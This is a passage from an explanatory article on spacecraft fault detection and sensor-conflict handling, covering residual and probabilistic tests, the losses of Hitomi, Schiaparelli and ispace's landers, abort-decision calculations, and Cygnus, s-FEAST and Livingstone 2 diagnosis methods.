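The F1 score combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct, with 1 as a perfect score. The residual test caught most faults at some point, but only about a fifth of its alarms were correct.

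When the magnetometer's readings dropped to zero, the residual (the difference between the readings and the local filter's predictions) jumped. The filter then changed its estimate of the gyroscope's bias until its predictions matched the false readings, so the residual shrank while the fault continued. When the magnetometer recovered, its first correct readings disagreed with predictions based on the corrupted bias estimate, so the test flagged the healthy sensor.

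The distance from the master estimate stayed large throughout, because the other local filters had not made the same adjustment. For this fault, the neural network's advantage made little difference to the final attitude. Jeuken's measure of accumulated attitude error was 16.3 with no fault and 615 with a fault and no detection. The residual test reduced the error only to 336, and each of the other methods reduced it to below 17.

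The neural network did much better than the distance measure on gradual faults, finding the stuck star tracker in 7 to 14 seconds rather than 30 to 72. But it needs one of the more powerful computers available for such small satellites, and even then it can run only at a limited rate. All the local filters also used the same gyroscope, so if it drifts, every local estimate can drift too. Jeuken identifies this gyroscope as a single point of failure.

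### Probabilities for competing explanations

The software can calculate how probable each explanation is instead of applying a yes-or-no test. Suppose the lander's designer allows for two explanations, that both sources are healthy or that the altimeter has failed. The designer gives a failure a prior probability of 0.001 and assumes that a failed altimeter is typically wrong by about 1,000 m. A 600 m residual is then about 4.6 million times as likely under a failure as under ordinary noise. Even with the low prior, the software would put the probability of a failed altimeter above 99.9 percent.

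The designer could add a third explanation, that the estimate has drifted, with the same prior probability and typical error as an altimeter failure. Drift would explain the residual equally well, so the probability of a failed altimeter would fall to about 50 percent. If the designer considered drift three times as likely as an altimeter failure, that probability would fall to 25 percent. The result depends on the designer's assumptions even when the residual stays the same.

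In *Fault Tolerant Relative Navigation using Inertial and Relative Sensors*, Hoffmann, Gorinevsky and colleagues used this approach for a simulated docking. Their software compared two explanations for the docking sensor's last 20 readings: that the sensor was healthy or that it was faulty. It recalculated all 20 with each new reading, so a later reading could change how it interpreted an earlier one. Once a fault was no longer within the last 20 readings, the software could use the sensor again.

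A series of readings can distinguish between explanations that a single reading cannot. On the example lander, an uncorrected accelerometer bias would make the residual grow with the square of time, while a crater floor would leave it constant during a vertical descent.

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the inertial unit never fails, so their software could not identify it as the cause of a disagreement. Dropping the docking sensor also left the spacecraft with only inertial data and a growing error, so they proposed aborting before a collision became probable. Designers can include more possible causes, such as a common-cause failure of two sensors, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional sensor that might fail.

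In *Health Monitoring of a Satellite System*, Chen, Ng and colleagues calculated probabilities for ten explanations: no fault, or a fault in one of three thrusters, three gyroscopes or three attitude sensors. They used residuals from nine filters, along with three checks that each omitted one attitude sensor. In simulation, the software took a fraction of a second to identify attitude-sensor errors ten times as large as the normal noise. It briefly confused two of the gyroscopes, but this would not matter if it declared a fault only when the probability exceeded 0.9.

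Here too, the residual from a constant error faded while the fault persisted, so the software had to identify the fault early. The method also assumed that only one fault occurs at a time and that GPS is always healthy. A percentage calculated this way is useful to an operator only if the list of explanations is reasonably complete, and whether the operator can trust the number depends on how well it is calibrated.

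### Physical limits and a third source

Plausibility checks use facts about the vehicle and its surroundings that the residual doesn't include. Some run before the software considers the reading's value. Carpenter and D'Souza list checks for whether the Moon blocks the line of sight, whether a signal has passed through too much atmosphere, and whether the Sun is too close to the signal's path.

Other checks compare the change between readings with the lander's motion. At 30 m/s, the example lander descends 3 m in a tenth of a second, so its own movement cannot explain a 600 m jump between readings taken that far apart. In a vertical descent the ground below stays the same, so a false echo is the more likely cause. If the lander is also moving sideways, the designer has to decide how steep a slope the check should allow, and a limit that is too strict will reject correct readings of a real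 cliff.

Another test is whether geometry could explain the disagreement. An altimeter measures along the direction it points, so if the lander were tilted by 37° over flat ground, a reading of 3,000 m would correspond to a height of 2,400 m. A star tracker could quickly confirm or rule out a tilt that large. Software can also reject physically impossible estimates, such as the below-ground altitude that Europe's Schiaparelli lander calculated in 2016 while still high above Mars.

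These checks catch only readings that are impossible or very unlikely. Both 2,400 m and 3,000 m are reasonable heights for a lander in descent, and the frozen vanes near Bilbao also gave reasonable angles at first.

A different kind of sensor can help here too. If the lander's camera again reads 2,950 m, give or take 100 m, its disagreement score is 15.1 with the estimate but only 0.25 with the altimeter. This makes an altimeter fault much less likely. The estimate may still be correct, however, because the camera and the altimeter both measure height above the ground directly below. Over a crater floor, they would agree with each other but differ from a correct estimate of height above the plain. A map of the terrain, or radio tracking from Earth, could help distinguish a crater from drift in the estimate.

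The software can also keep a backup estimate that no sensor reading has corrected since it was started. NASA recommends one, as do Carpenter and D'Souza, for comparison and for restarting a filter that has gone wrong. If a faulty altimeter gradually makes the main estimate less accurate, a growing gap between the two estimates can reveal the fault. But the backup also drifts. Carpenter and D'Souza give errors of tens of kilometres for one compact form used in Earth orbit, so a lander would need a fresh backup at the start of its descent. If the backup uses the same inertial unit as the main estimate, it will repeat any drift in that unit, so two matching heights of 2,400 m could both be wrong.

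## Three spacecraft lost after their software trusted the wrong source

Three uncrewed spacecraft broke up or crashed between 2016 and 2023 after their software relied on incorrect internal estimates. In each case, readings from a working instrument aboard contradicted the estimate. The designers had written rules with sensible aims for handling such contradictions.

### Hitomi

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray observatory that orbited about 575 km above the Earth. It launched on 17 February 2016 and broke up on 26 March, before regular observations began. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million. JAXA, the space agency that ran the mission, gives the fullest account of the loss in its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

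Hitomi's software calculated the satellite's attitude from gyroscopes and a star tracker. A Kalman filter combined their readings and estimated the gyroscopes' bias, which the software subtracted from the gyroscope readings. If the estimated bias was too large, a motionless satellite would appear to be rotating.

On 26 March, Hitomi turned from the Crab Nebula towards a distant galaxy. It was due to finish at 03:22 Japanese time, but the Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00. JAXA gives this sequence for what followed:

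1. At about 04:10, the star tracker locked on to the stars and the filter restarted. The designers had set a high gain for restarts, so the bias estimate jumped. It had done so after earlier manoeuvres too, and further star tracker readings had soon brought it down.
2. This time the star tracker lost its lock almost at once, probably because it had too few bright stars in view. Without new readings, the bias estimate stayed at 21.7° per hour. The true bias was about 0.3° per hour.
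3. The software calculated that the satellite was rotating and used the reaction wheels (flywheels that turn the satellite by changing speed) to stop it. This set the motionless satellite turning at about 22° per hour.
4. By 04:14 the star tracker was working again, but the attitude it measured was now more than 1° from the estimate. The software rejected any star tracker reading that far out, so it rejected all of them.

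Hitomi was out of contact during those minutes, so JAXA reconstructed the first steps from later telemetry and simulations with the flight software. The stuck bias and the continuing rejections appeared in the telemetry itself.

At 21.7° per hour, an error of 1° builds up in 2 minutes and 46 seconds. If the star tracker had recovered a minute and a half sooner, the filter would probably have accepted its readings and corrected the bias. Once the error exceeded 1°, the star tracker was permanently locked out, because Hitomi's limit stayed at 1° however long the readings went unused.

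JAXA gives two reasons for the limit. Star trackers produce occasional bad readings, and the designers did not want these to disturb the attitude. The gyroscopes were also accurate enough to manage without the star tracker for a while, which would give people on the ground time to deal with a problem. The designers set the restart gain high so that the filter would settle quickly and leave more time for astronomy. Reviewers noticed before launch that the bias estimate rose after a restart, but they left the settings alone, though not everyone on the committee agreed.

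Hitomi carried a second star tracker, but operators had not finished adjusting the trackers' settings and were using only one. Using both as planned might not have helped. If one tracker became unavailable, the software would have stopped using the other as well, because relying on a single tracker could shift the attitude slightly for minutes at a time and spoil an observation.

### Six hours in the wrong attitude

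As Hitomi turned, its solar panels moved away from the Sun. Fault protection was supposed to detect this, but it calculated the Sun's direction from the same faulty attitude estimate, so the result showed the panels still facing the Sun.

The satellite had a sun sensor that could have revealed the error. The designers left it out of this check because it measured accurately only within 20°, while normal observations could tilt the satellite by up to 30°. They worried that the sensor would trigger safe mode unnecessarily and interrupt observations.

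They also considered two automatic triggers, one for when the star tracker's readings went unused and one for when the Sun was more than 41° off. They adopted neither and relied on people on the ground to respond, but did not give them clear enough instructions. If the panels had squarely faced the Sun at 04:10, the 41° trigger would have acted at about 06:03, four and a half hours before the satellite broke up. A different starting tilt within the normal range would have changed that time by less than an hour and a half.

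Ground stations contacted the satellite three times during those hours, from Spain at 05:49 and 07:31 and from Australia at 09:52. The telemetry showed an abnormal attitude and odd temperatures each time, and low power on the two passes in sunlight. By the third contact, the Sun was about 123° from the direction the panels faced. But since 17 March, JAXA had used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and had assigned nobody to monitor the telemetry they received.

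Meanwhile, the reaction wheels were storing increasing angular momentum. Hitomi normally shed it with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but the software needed the correct attitude to use them. At the last contact, the wheels held 112 of the permitted 120 newton-metre-seconds. A few minutes later they reached the limit, and fault protection switched the spacecraft to a safe mode that used thrusters and the sun sensor.

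This should have ended the emergency, since the safe mode no longer relied on the faulty estimate to find the Sun. But the thrusters were using wrong settings, which operators had uploaded on 28 February after extending a long boom changed Hitomi's balance. A worker at a support company had entered negative numbers where the software required positive ones, and nobody had tested the result in the simulator. Thruster firings meant to slow the rotation sped it up instead.

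JAXA estimates that Hitomi broke up at about 10:37. In JAXA's simulations, the solar panels snapped when the spacecraft was spinning at about 150° per second, or 25 turns a minute.

With an earlier alarm, the satellite might not have used its thrusters. According to JAXA, a sun sensor with a wider field of view could have triggered a different safe mode, which used the reaction wheels. The satellite would then have switched to its backup attitude computer, reset the bias and shed the stored momentum normally. Instead, fault protection acted only when the wheels reached their limit, so it went almost directly to the thrusters, which had faulty settings.

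### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a 577 kg test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars, crashed on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the official inquiry. The lander had one inertial unit and a radar to measure its height above the ground and its speed. *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) explains that it had almost no redundant equipment. The project had planned redundant electronics but dropped them when money ran short.

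The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing rapidly beneath it. One gyroscope saturated, meaning it reached the highest rotation rate it could measure. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) gives this limit as 187.5° per second and the duration of the saturation as about one second.

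While the saturation warning was on, the software treated the lander as rotating steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. Adding up this false rotation put the attitude estimate off by about 165°, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The size of the error depended on how long the warning lasted. The project team expected it to last 15 milliseconds, which at 187.5° per second would add less than 3° of false rotation. A warning lasting 0.9 seconds adds about 169°. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the warning had lasted 15 milliseconds.

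The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally for about a minute with the wrong attitude estimate. Then the radar came on. The software had to correct the radar's distances for the lander's tilt:

height = measured distance × cos(angle from vertical)

At 14:46:38 UTC, the radar's central beam measured 4,764 m to the ground. With the lander's true tilt of about 5°, that corresponds to a height of about 4,750 m. With a tilt of 165°, the cosine is negative, so the calculated height is about −4,600 m, far below the surface.

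The software detected that the radar and the inertial data disagreed. Its designers had considered only radar faults as a possible cause, so it initially kept the radar data out of the navigation calculation. After the consistency check failed for more than 5 seconds, the software used the radar data anyway, because the lander could not land without it. It also kept using the incorrect attitude estimate, and so calculated a negative height from the radar's correct distances.

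The remaining steps followed quickly:

1. At 14:46:49, the software released the parachute because the calculated height was below the release limit.
2. Two seconds later, it started the thrusters.
3. Three seconds after that, it turned them off. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says they should have fired for 30 seconds.
4. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

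The software switched the thrusters off when the sum of the lander's kinetic and potential energy fell below a limit. At 79 m/s, roughly the speed Aboudan and colleagues calculated for the parachute descent, kinetic energy is about 3,100 joules per kilogram. A height of −3,600 m would contribute about −13,000 joules per kilogram under Martian gravity. The total was therefore far below the limit, even though the lander was high and moving fast.

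This explanation is well supported. Five weeks after the crash, ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reported that the radar had worked correctly and that computer simulations using the faulty data had reproduced the control system's behaviour.

Schiaparelli also had enough information aboard to detect the error. Its radar had four beams pointing in different directions, and over flat ground the distances they measure can be used to calculate both height and tilt. From two sets of readings 10 seconds apart, Aboudan and colleagues calculated heights of 5,544 m and 4,756 m, and tilts of 20.5° and 4.9°. They did this after the flight, when they could confirm from maps that the ground was flat. Even so, Tolker-Nielsen judges that the lander might have landed softly if its software had used the radar this way.

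Much simpler checks would have revealed the error. A lander under a parachute cannot be below ground, and it cannot drop from 3.7 km to a negative height in a second. It also could not have been upside down, because its downward-facing radar was receiving echoes from the surface.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

In April 2023, ispace's HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander began its descent to the Moon from about 100 km. Its height estimate at first agreed with its laser rangefinder. When the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground dropped away and the measured height jumped by about 3 km. According to ispace (2023), the software treated the difference as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

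The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for the last moments before touchdown. Its estimated height was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. At 1 m/s, it would have needed 83 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel first and fell, hitting the surface at more than 100 m/s.

The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of the 5 km error. Drift may have contributed to the rest, since nothing corrected the height estimate once the software ignored the rangefinder, but ispace has not said how much each contributed.

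According to SpaceNews, Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the company deliberately chose the rejection rule "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The rule understandably seemed safe, since the estimate had agreed with the rangefinder until the jump.

The rule also suited the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace later moved the landing to Atlas Crater to offer more to its customers. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company chose the final target only a month before launch, and that its simulations for the earlier site did not prepare the software for the new terrain. The US company Draper had written the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

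Unlike Schiaparelli's, the lander's calculated height was not obviously impossible when the conflict began. But maps of the Moon showed the crater, and the software could have used a map of the flight path to predict the jump. Later, the lander was descending steadily with an estimated height of zero. If that estimate had been right, the lander would have touched down within seconds, so each further second without a touchdown made the estimate less believable.

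### The shared assumption

| | Hitomi | Schiaparelli | HAKUTO-R Mission 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong in the estimate | Gyroscope bias stuck too high | Saturated gyroscope read as steady rotation | No allowance for the crater |
| Correct instrument | Star tracker | Radar | Laser rangefinder |
| What the software did with it | Rejected it | Held it back, then combined it with the wrong attitude | Rejected it |
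| Purpose of the rule | Protect observations from bad readings | Allow a landing despite radar trouble | Survive a broken rangefinder |
| Other evidence | Sun sensor, power, telemetry | Four radar beams, impossible height | Terrain maps, no touchdown |

All three designs treated a disagreement between a sensor and the internal estimate as a possible fault in the sensor alone. Designers have some reason to favour the internal estimate, which keeps running when glare or dust blinds other sensors. But its accuracy depends on earlier corrections and on assumptions about the flight, and none of the three rules checked whether those were still valid.

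The error also affected the functions that should have caught it or limited the damage. Hitomi's fault protection used the estimated attitude to check the Sun's direction. Schiaparelli's software used its estimated height to decide when to drop the parachute and stop the thrusters. A check that uses an estimate can keep passing while the estimate is wrong, provided the estimate is self-consistent. The power loss from Hitomi's panels and the echoes received by Schiaparelli's radar were valuable signs because they did not depend on the software's calculations.

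All three spacecraft were lost because of a fault in which situations their software's rules covered, so better code would not have been enough to save them. Tolker-Nielsen reports that Schiaparelli's software behaved as specified, apart from a sign error in the specification that had no effect on the outcome. The other two spacecraft also followed rules that their designers had chosen.

### Where the cases differ

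Limiting how long software can reject a sensor might have helped two of the three spacecraft. JAXA made a similar recommendation after Hitomi, that a spacecraft should not reject its star tracker for long periods. Readmitting the star tracker would probably have corrected the bias on Hitomi. A time limit might also have saved the ispace lander, since its rangefinder was right.

Schiaparelli's software had such a time limit and readmitted a correct sensor after 5 seconds. The lander crashed anyway because the attitude estimate used to interpret the radar was still wrong. A time limit works only if the readmitted sensor can correct the part of the estimate that is wrong. JAXA's other recommendation, to check the attitude against independent evidence such as the sun sensor or the power supply, comes closer to addressing Schiaparelli's problem.

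Hitomi was lost only after a second mistake, in its thruster settings. The sensor conflict had left the satellite turning slowly, with falling power and overloaded reaction wheels. With correct settings, its safe mode would probably have pointed it at the Sun until controllers could help. The other two spacecraft had no comparable fallback during descent, so the wrong estimate was enough to destroy them.

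Ground controllers had very different chances to intervene. Hitomi spent more than six hours in the wrong attitude and had three ground contacts during that time. Schiaparelli released its parachute about 8 seconds after the failed check began, far less time than a radio signal takes to reach Earth. The ispace lander was close enough to Earth to exchange signals quickly, and it kept its radio link until impact. But ispace says the operation appeared to be going as expected until the scheduled landing time.

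### What the losses leave unknown

Three accidents are enough to show that the internal estimate can be the source of a conflict, but not how often it is or whether the rules prevented more spacecraft losses than they caused.

Suppose a sensor and an estimate disagree on 100 flights. The sensor is wrong on 90 of them and the estimate on 10, and trusting the wrong one always destroys the spacecraft. Always trusting the estimate would lose 10 spacecraft, while always trusting the sensor would lose 90. Yet an investigator who studied only the 10 spacecraft lost by trusting the estimate would find that the estimate had been wrong every time.

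Nobody knows how often such rules discard bad readings rather than good ones. None of the three inquiries counted the times a similar rule had discarded a bad reading and the flight had continued safely, and such events rarely prompt an inquiry. Sensor faults do happen on lunar landers. ispace (2025) blamed the hard landing of its second lander on an anomaly in the laser rangefinder, the instrument that its first lander had wrongly ignored.

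Success can also hide a spacecraft's weaknesses. Hitomi survived 19 earlier star tracker interruptions or invalid readings in its five weeks in orbit. These showed that its design could handle brief interruptions, but not that it could handle one long enough for the error to pass 1°. ESA quotes Jan Woerner, its director general at the time, as saying that if Schiaparelli's gyroscope had not saturated and the lander had touched down safely, the agency probably would not have found the other weaknesses that contributed to the crash.

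## Acting before the disagreement is resolved

The designers of Hitomi, Schiaparelli and ispace's first lander decided before launch which source their software would rely on in a conflict. Software can also leave the conflict unresolved and choose an action that is tolerable whichever source is right. It can continue on the estimate that is safest to act on, slow down, hold, gather evidence, abort, enter safe mode or request human input. The phase of flight determines how many of these options are available.

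### What each phase of flight allows

A satellite in cruise can usually wait in safe mode for a day or a week while people on the ground look for the cause of the disagreement.

Waiting uses up a larger share of a short mission. Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *AI Space Cortex*, discuss a proposed lander for Jupiter's moon Europa that would run on a battery and could reach Earth by radio for only about 40 hours in every 85. If it entered safe mode just after losing contact, it could use up 45 hours of battery life before anyone on Earth learned of the problem. They propose that the lander diagnose and repair many of its own faults.

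A docking vehicle can't ignore a conflict between its sensors, because it could hit its target, but it can stop or back away. Sometimes a pause is enough to resolve the conflict. Gorinevsky, Hoffmann and colleagues (2008), in *Fault Tolerance of Relative Navigation Sensing in Docking Approach of Spacecraft*, studied optical docking sensors, which glinting sunlight can disrupt. In low Earth orbit the Sun's direction changes by about 5° in 100 seconds, and they expected that to be enough to clear the glint. The example lander can't wait that long, because it has at most 100 seconds before it reaches the surface.

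In one docking analysis, the vehicle carries a main sensor and a backup that takes about 5 seconds to start. If the main sensor fails, the vehicle switches to the backup, and if that fails too, it aborts. The analysis counts aborts separately from mishaps, which occur when the software treats a faulty sensor as healthy. A stricter fault test turns some mishaps into aborts, but it does the same to some successful dockings. For simplicity, the analysis assumes that a safe abort is always possible.

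A lander can't make that assumption, and it uses fuel every second before touchdown. The Moon's gravity adds about 1.62 m/s of downward speed each second, which the engine has to cancel. Hovering for 30 seconds therefore takes as much fuel as changing speed by about 49 m/s. A lander low on fuel may be unable to hover or climb back to orbit, so it would have to land using the safest available estimate.

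For the example lander, that estimate is the lower height, 2,400 m. If the crew brake for 2,400 m and the surface is 3,000 m below, they finish braking 600 m too high. With fuel for another 60 seconds, they can still land by averaging 10 m/s the rest of the way. If they brake for 3,000 m and the surface is 2,400 m below, they hit it while still descending fast. But the lower height is not safer for every decision. Schiaparelli dropped its parachute too early because its calculated height was too low.

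### When to abort

A simple rule is to abort when the chance of disaster times the harm it would cause exceeds the harm of aborting. If losing the lander and its crew would be 50 times as bad as giving up the landing, the threshold is a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, or 2 percent.

If the two heights are equally likely to be right, landing by the altimeter carries about a 50 percent chance of disaster, so the crew should not do it. Whether they should land by the lower height depends on the fuel reserve. Suppose the lander would run out of fuel one time in ten if the surface were 600 m further down. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent, and the crew should still abort. With a larger reserve, the lander might run out only one time in 50, which would lower the risk to 1 percent. The crew could then reasonably land without learning which source was wrong.

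This calculation treats the abort as perfectly safe. If the abort has its own chance *q* of ending in disaster, the threshold becomes:

threshold = q + (1 − q) / 50

| Chance that the abort ends in disaster | Abort if the risk of landing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 21.6% |

A crew facing a 5 percent risk in landing should abort if aborting carries a 1 percent risk, but land if aborting also carries a 5 percent risk.

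The invented costs affect the abort threshold most when the abort is nearly safe. If a disaster cost 1,000 units instead of 50, the threshold for a perfectly safe abort would fall from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. For an abort with a 5 percent risk, it would fall only from 6.9 to 5.1 percent. At the higher cost, the rule comes close to choosing whichever option is less likely to kill the crew.

The two risks can also share a cause. If the heights differ because the inertial unit has drifted, the same unit may give an inaccurate attitude reading during the climb to orbit. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the altimeter had failed fell from over 99.9 percent to 25 percent when the designer's assumptions changed.

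The crew may also have time for a check before deciding. Suppose an immediate abort carries a 1 percent risk, for an expected loss of 1.49 units. A 30-second check would leave the lander lower, raising the risk of a later abort to 3 percent and the expected loss to 2.47. If the check settles the disagreement, the crew can land with a 0.5 percent risk, for an expected loss of 0.25. The check is worth making if it has at least a 44 percent chance of settling the disagreement. Near the surface, the expected loss from a late abort rises steeply, so the same check may no longer be worthwhile.

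### Steps that nobody can undo

A lander that slows down because of a false reading wastes some fuel but can speed up again when better evidence arrives, whereas releasing its parachute because of a false reading cannot be undone.

The abort rule also determines how much evidence such a step needs. Suppose the software must cut the engine once the lander touches down. Waiting an extra second after touchdown does 1 unit of harm, and cutting the engine while still high up does 1,000. The software should cut the engine only when the chance of still being in the air is below about 0.1 percent. A single height estimate rarely justifies that much confidence, but one confirmed by a signal from the landing legs could, provided the two don't share a fault.

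Schiaparelli's parachute release and thruster cut-off relied on the same wrong height estimate. Requiring several conditions before each action would have helped only if at least one did not depend on that estimate, such as the time since the parachute opened.

Delay can also have irreversible consequences. A lander that keeps its parachute too long may have too little height left to brake with its engines. The designer therefore has to set a deadline for such a step as well as a standard of evidence, and decide what the software should do if the deadline arrives before the evidence meets that standard.

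### How Cygnus approaches the space station

Cygnus is an uncrewed cargo ship that flies to within about 10 m of the International Space Station, where the station's robotic arm captures it. *A Fault Management Strategy for Autonomous Rendezvous and Capture with the ISS* (Sargent, Mitchell and colleagues, 2011) describes a design that keeps an abort available throughout the approach.

Every measurement goes through three checks. The sensor tests itself, the software compares it with redundant sensors, and the navigation filter applies a gate. A single bad comparison doesn't usually disqualify a sensor. In one example, a gyroscope goes on probation after three faults in four samples and returns to normal if its readings improve. Removal requires more evidence, four faults in five samples, and lasts until someone commands a reset.

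Cygnus uses GPS until it is about 700 m from the space station, then changes to lidar, which measures distance and direction with a laser. Engineers kept the GPS and lidar navigation filters separate because they knew the lidar's real performance only within its operating range. The separation means the software can compare the two results before using the lidar to steer.

Cygnus approaches the station from below and pauses at hold points 250, 30 and 10 m away. It needs mission control's permission to go beyond the first of these into the keep-out sphere, the protected zone around the station. Until it has that permission, it must follow a path that would keep it outside the sphere for at least four orbits if its engines stopped.

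Software aboard Cygnus checks that the spacecraft stays within a corridor around its planned path, with limits on position, speed and the size of its orbit relative to the station's. Engineers set these limits so that an abort from anywhere inside the corridor is safe. If Cygnus is about to leave the corridor, the software aborts, even if it has not identified a fault. Operators can also command an abort. The abort uses one of two fixed burns, so nobody has to design an escape in an emergency. The burn has to take Cygnus out of a larger zone around the station within 90 minutes and keep it out for at least 24 hours.

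The corridor monitor depends on the estimated position. A wrong estimate could place Cygnus inside the corridor when it was outside, much as Hitomi's faulty attitude estimate showed its panels facing the Sun when they were not. The protection therefore relies on the sensor checks, which Sargent and colleagues tested by injecting two successive faults into simulated flights while Cygnus was still in development.

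### Manoeuvres that reveal the fault

A spacecraft can move in a way that makes the competing explanations predict different readings, instead of just waiting for more readings. Engineers call this active diagnosis.

The example lander could do this by tilting, which lengthens the distance its altimeter measures over flat ground. If the altimeter is right and the surface is 3,000 m below, a 20° tilt adds 193 m. If the true height is 2,400 m and a fault adds a constant 600 m, the same tilt adds 154 m. Both figures leave out the descent, which the software can subtract. The two predictions differ by 39 m, while ordinary noise in the change between two readings is about 14 m. Averaging several readings before and after the tilt would make the two cases easier to tell apart.

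If the engine keeps supporting the lander's weight during the test, holding the tilt for 5 seconds adds about 3 m/s of sideways speed, and the lander falls 150 m in that time. Sloping ground could also spoil the comparison. The test can't distinguish a drifted estimate from a crater, because the altimeter is correct in both cases.

Ragan (2025), in *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, developed software called s-FEAST that chooses such tests automatically. It starts with a list of possible thruster and sensor faults and a probability for each. It then simulates many sequences of thruster firings and the readings that might follow, and looks for the sequence most likely to single out one fault. The score is the sum of the squared fault probabilities, so forty equally likely faults score 0.025, two score 0.5, and certainty scores 1.

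A test to identify a dead thruster could fly the spacecraft into an obstacle, so the software also requires at least a 90 percent chance of staying safe at each step. Ragan scaled the scores so that any sequence meeting this requirement ranks above any that doesn't.

Ragan tried the method on a robot that floats over a very flat floor on a cushion of air. Both of its braking thrusters had failed and it was heading for a model comet. s-FEAST turned the robot, identified the failure and steered the robot away from the comet. The method had 0.78 seconds for each decision, enough to simulate about 85 possible futures.

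Ragan also ran 1,000 simulated trials per method, with the vehicle starting 10 m from an obstacle and moving towards it at 1 m/s.

| Method | Trials that stayed safe |
|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures per decision | 77.8% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures per decision | 62.4% |
| Control barrier function (checks the next step) | 39.7% |
| Sequential convex programming (plans a safe path) | 35.4% |
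| Random firings | 0.4% |

The barrier function and the path planner treated the most likely fault as the true one and made no manoeuvres to test it. They usually detected the dead thrusters only when they tried to brake. In an easier trial that started with the vehicle at rest, random thruster firings were good at finding faults, but only 17.4 percent of those runs stayed safe.

These results support testing early, while there is room to recover. They don't show that the method is ready for a crewed landing, since even the best version failed in more than a fifth of the trials on a collision course. The software also considered only 40 possible faults, and a real one may not be among them. Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* describes s-FEAST as an emergency response that takes over all the spacecraft's computing power. It adds that a spacecraft could run the tests before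 a risky step. For a lander, that would mean testing in orbit, where a bad result would cause only a delay.

### What Livingstone 2 showed in orbit

Livingstone 2 was NASA diagnosis software that flew on the satellite Earth Observing One in 2004 and 2005. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman explain in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that the software used a model of the satellite's imaging equipment to predict what should follow each command. When telemetry contradicted the prediction, it searched for component failures that could explain the difference.

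If an instrument's cover did not appear to open, for example, the cover could have jammed, its power supply could have failed, or the position sensor could be wrong. Each of the satellite's ordinary monitors generally checked one value against a limit, so a power failure could set off many alarms without identifying the cause. Livingstone 2 listed the possible causes and ranked them by likelihood. In two test scenarios, it started with two possible causes and used later readings to rule one out.

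The software passed 16 of 17 scenarios with simulated faults. It also monitored the satellite for at least 143 days, but no real fault occurred in the equipment it covered. That monitoring therefore tested whether the software raised false alarms, but not whether it could diagnose a real failure.

The software raised two false alarms, both because of missing or late information. In one case, it received data on the effects of some commands but not the commands themselves. In the other, an overloaded processor delayed the record of a command until after its effect had appeared, so the software diagnosed a normal change as a fault, which can happen even when its model is correct.

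Livingstone 2 also waited 8 to 40 seconds for telemetry to settle, which was acceptable for a camera in orbit. The example lander would fall 240 to 1,200 m in that time. The software did not indicate how serious a fault was, how soon it would become dangerous or what to do about it. A lander's crew would need to know these things more urgently than which part had failed.

### When the reading doesn't arrive

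A disagreement needs two readings. In June 2025, ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed because its laser rangefinder gave valid readings too late.

According to Spaceflight Now's *ispace's Resilience lander crash lands on the Moon*, the flight plan had the lander at an altitude of 3 km two minutes before touchdown and 1 km one minute before. Seradata's *Hakuto-R M2 'Resilience' crashes on Moon after laser rangefinder fault* (2025) reports that the lander did not get a height measurement until it was below 900 m and descending at 66 m/s instead of the planned 44 m/s.

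Stopping within 900 m takes an average deceleration of 1.1 m/s² from 44 m/s and 2.4 m/s² from 66 m/s, because the deceleration needed grows with the square of the speed. The engine also has to cancel the Moon's gravity, so it would have needed about 50% more thrust than planned. Newsday reports that the lander was still falling at 42 m/s when contact ended, five seconds before impact.

ispace traced the crash to the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the guidance software, the propulsion system and a mounting error. It concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or had performed worse than expected from the start. The supplier of the first lander's rangefinder had stopped making it, so this model was flying for the first time, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*.

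SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software changes ispace made after its first crash worked. But neither those changes nor a vote, a gate or a limit on consecutive rejections could supply a missing measurement. The software has to declare a fault if no measurement arrives by a deadline.

For the example lander, the deadline depends on how much height it needs to stop. If it is descending at 30 m/s and can slow by 1 m/s each second, it needs 30² / (2 × 1), or 450 m. If it has only the state estimate, with a standard error of 100 m, adding a margin of three standard errors raises this to 750 m. When the estimated height reaches 750 m without a valid altimeter reading, the lander should already be braking or aborting. Descending from 2,400 m at 30 m/s, it reaches that height in 55 seconds. An abort may have to start higher, because the lander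 has to stop falling before it can climb.

In 2025 ispace expected to spend up to 1.5 billion yen more on its next two missions, partly to choose its landing sensors again and test them more thoroughly. Its next lander passed a preliminary design review in November 2026 and is due to launch in 2028, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

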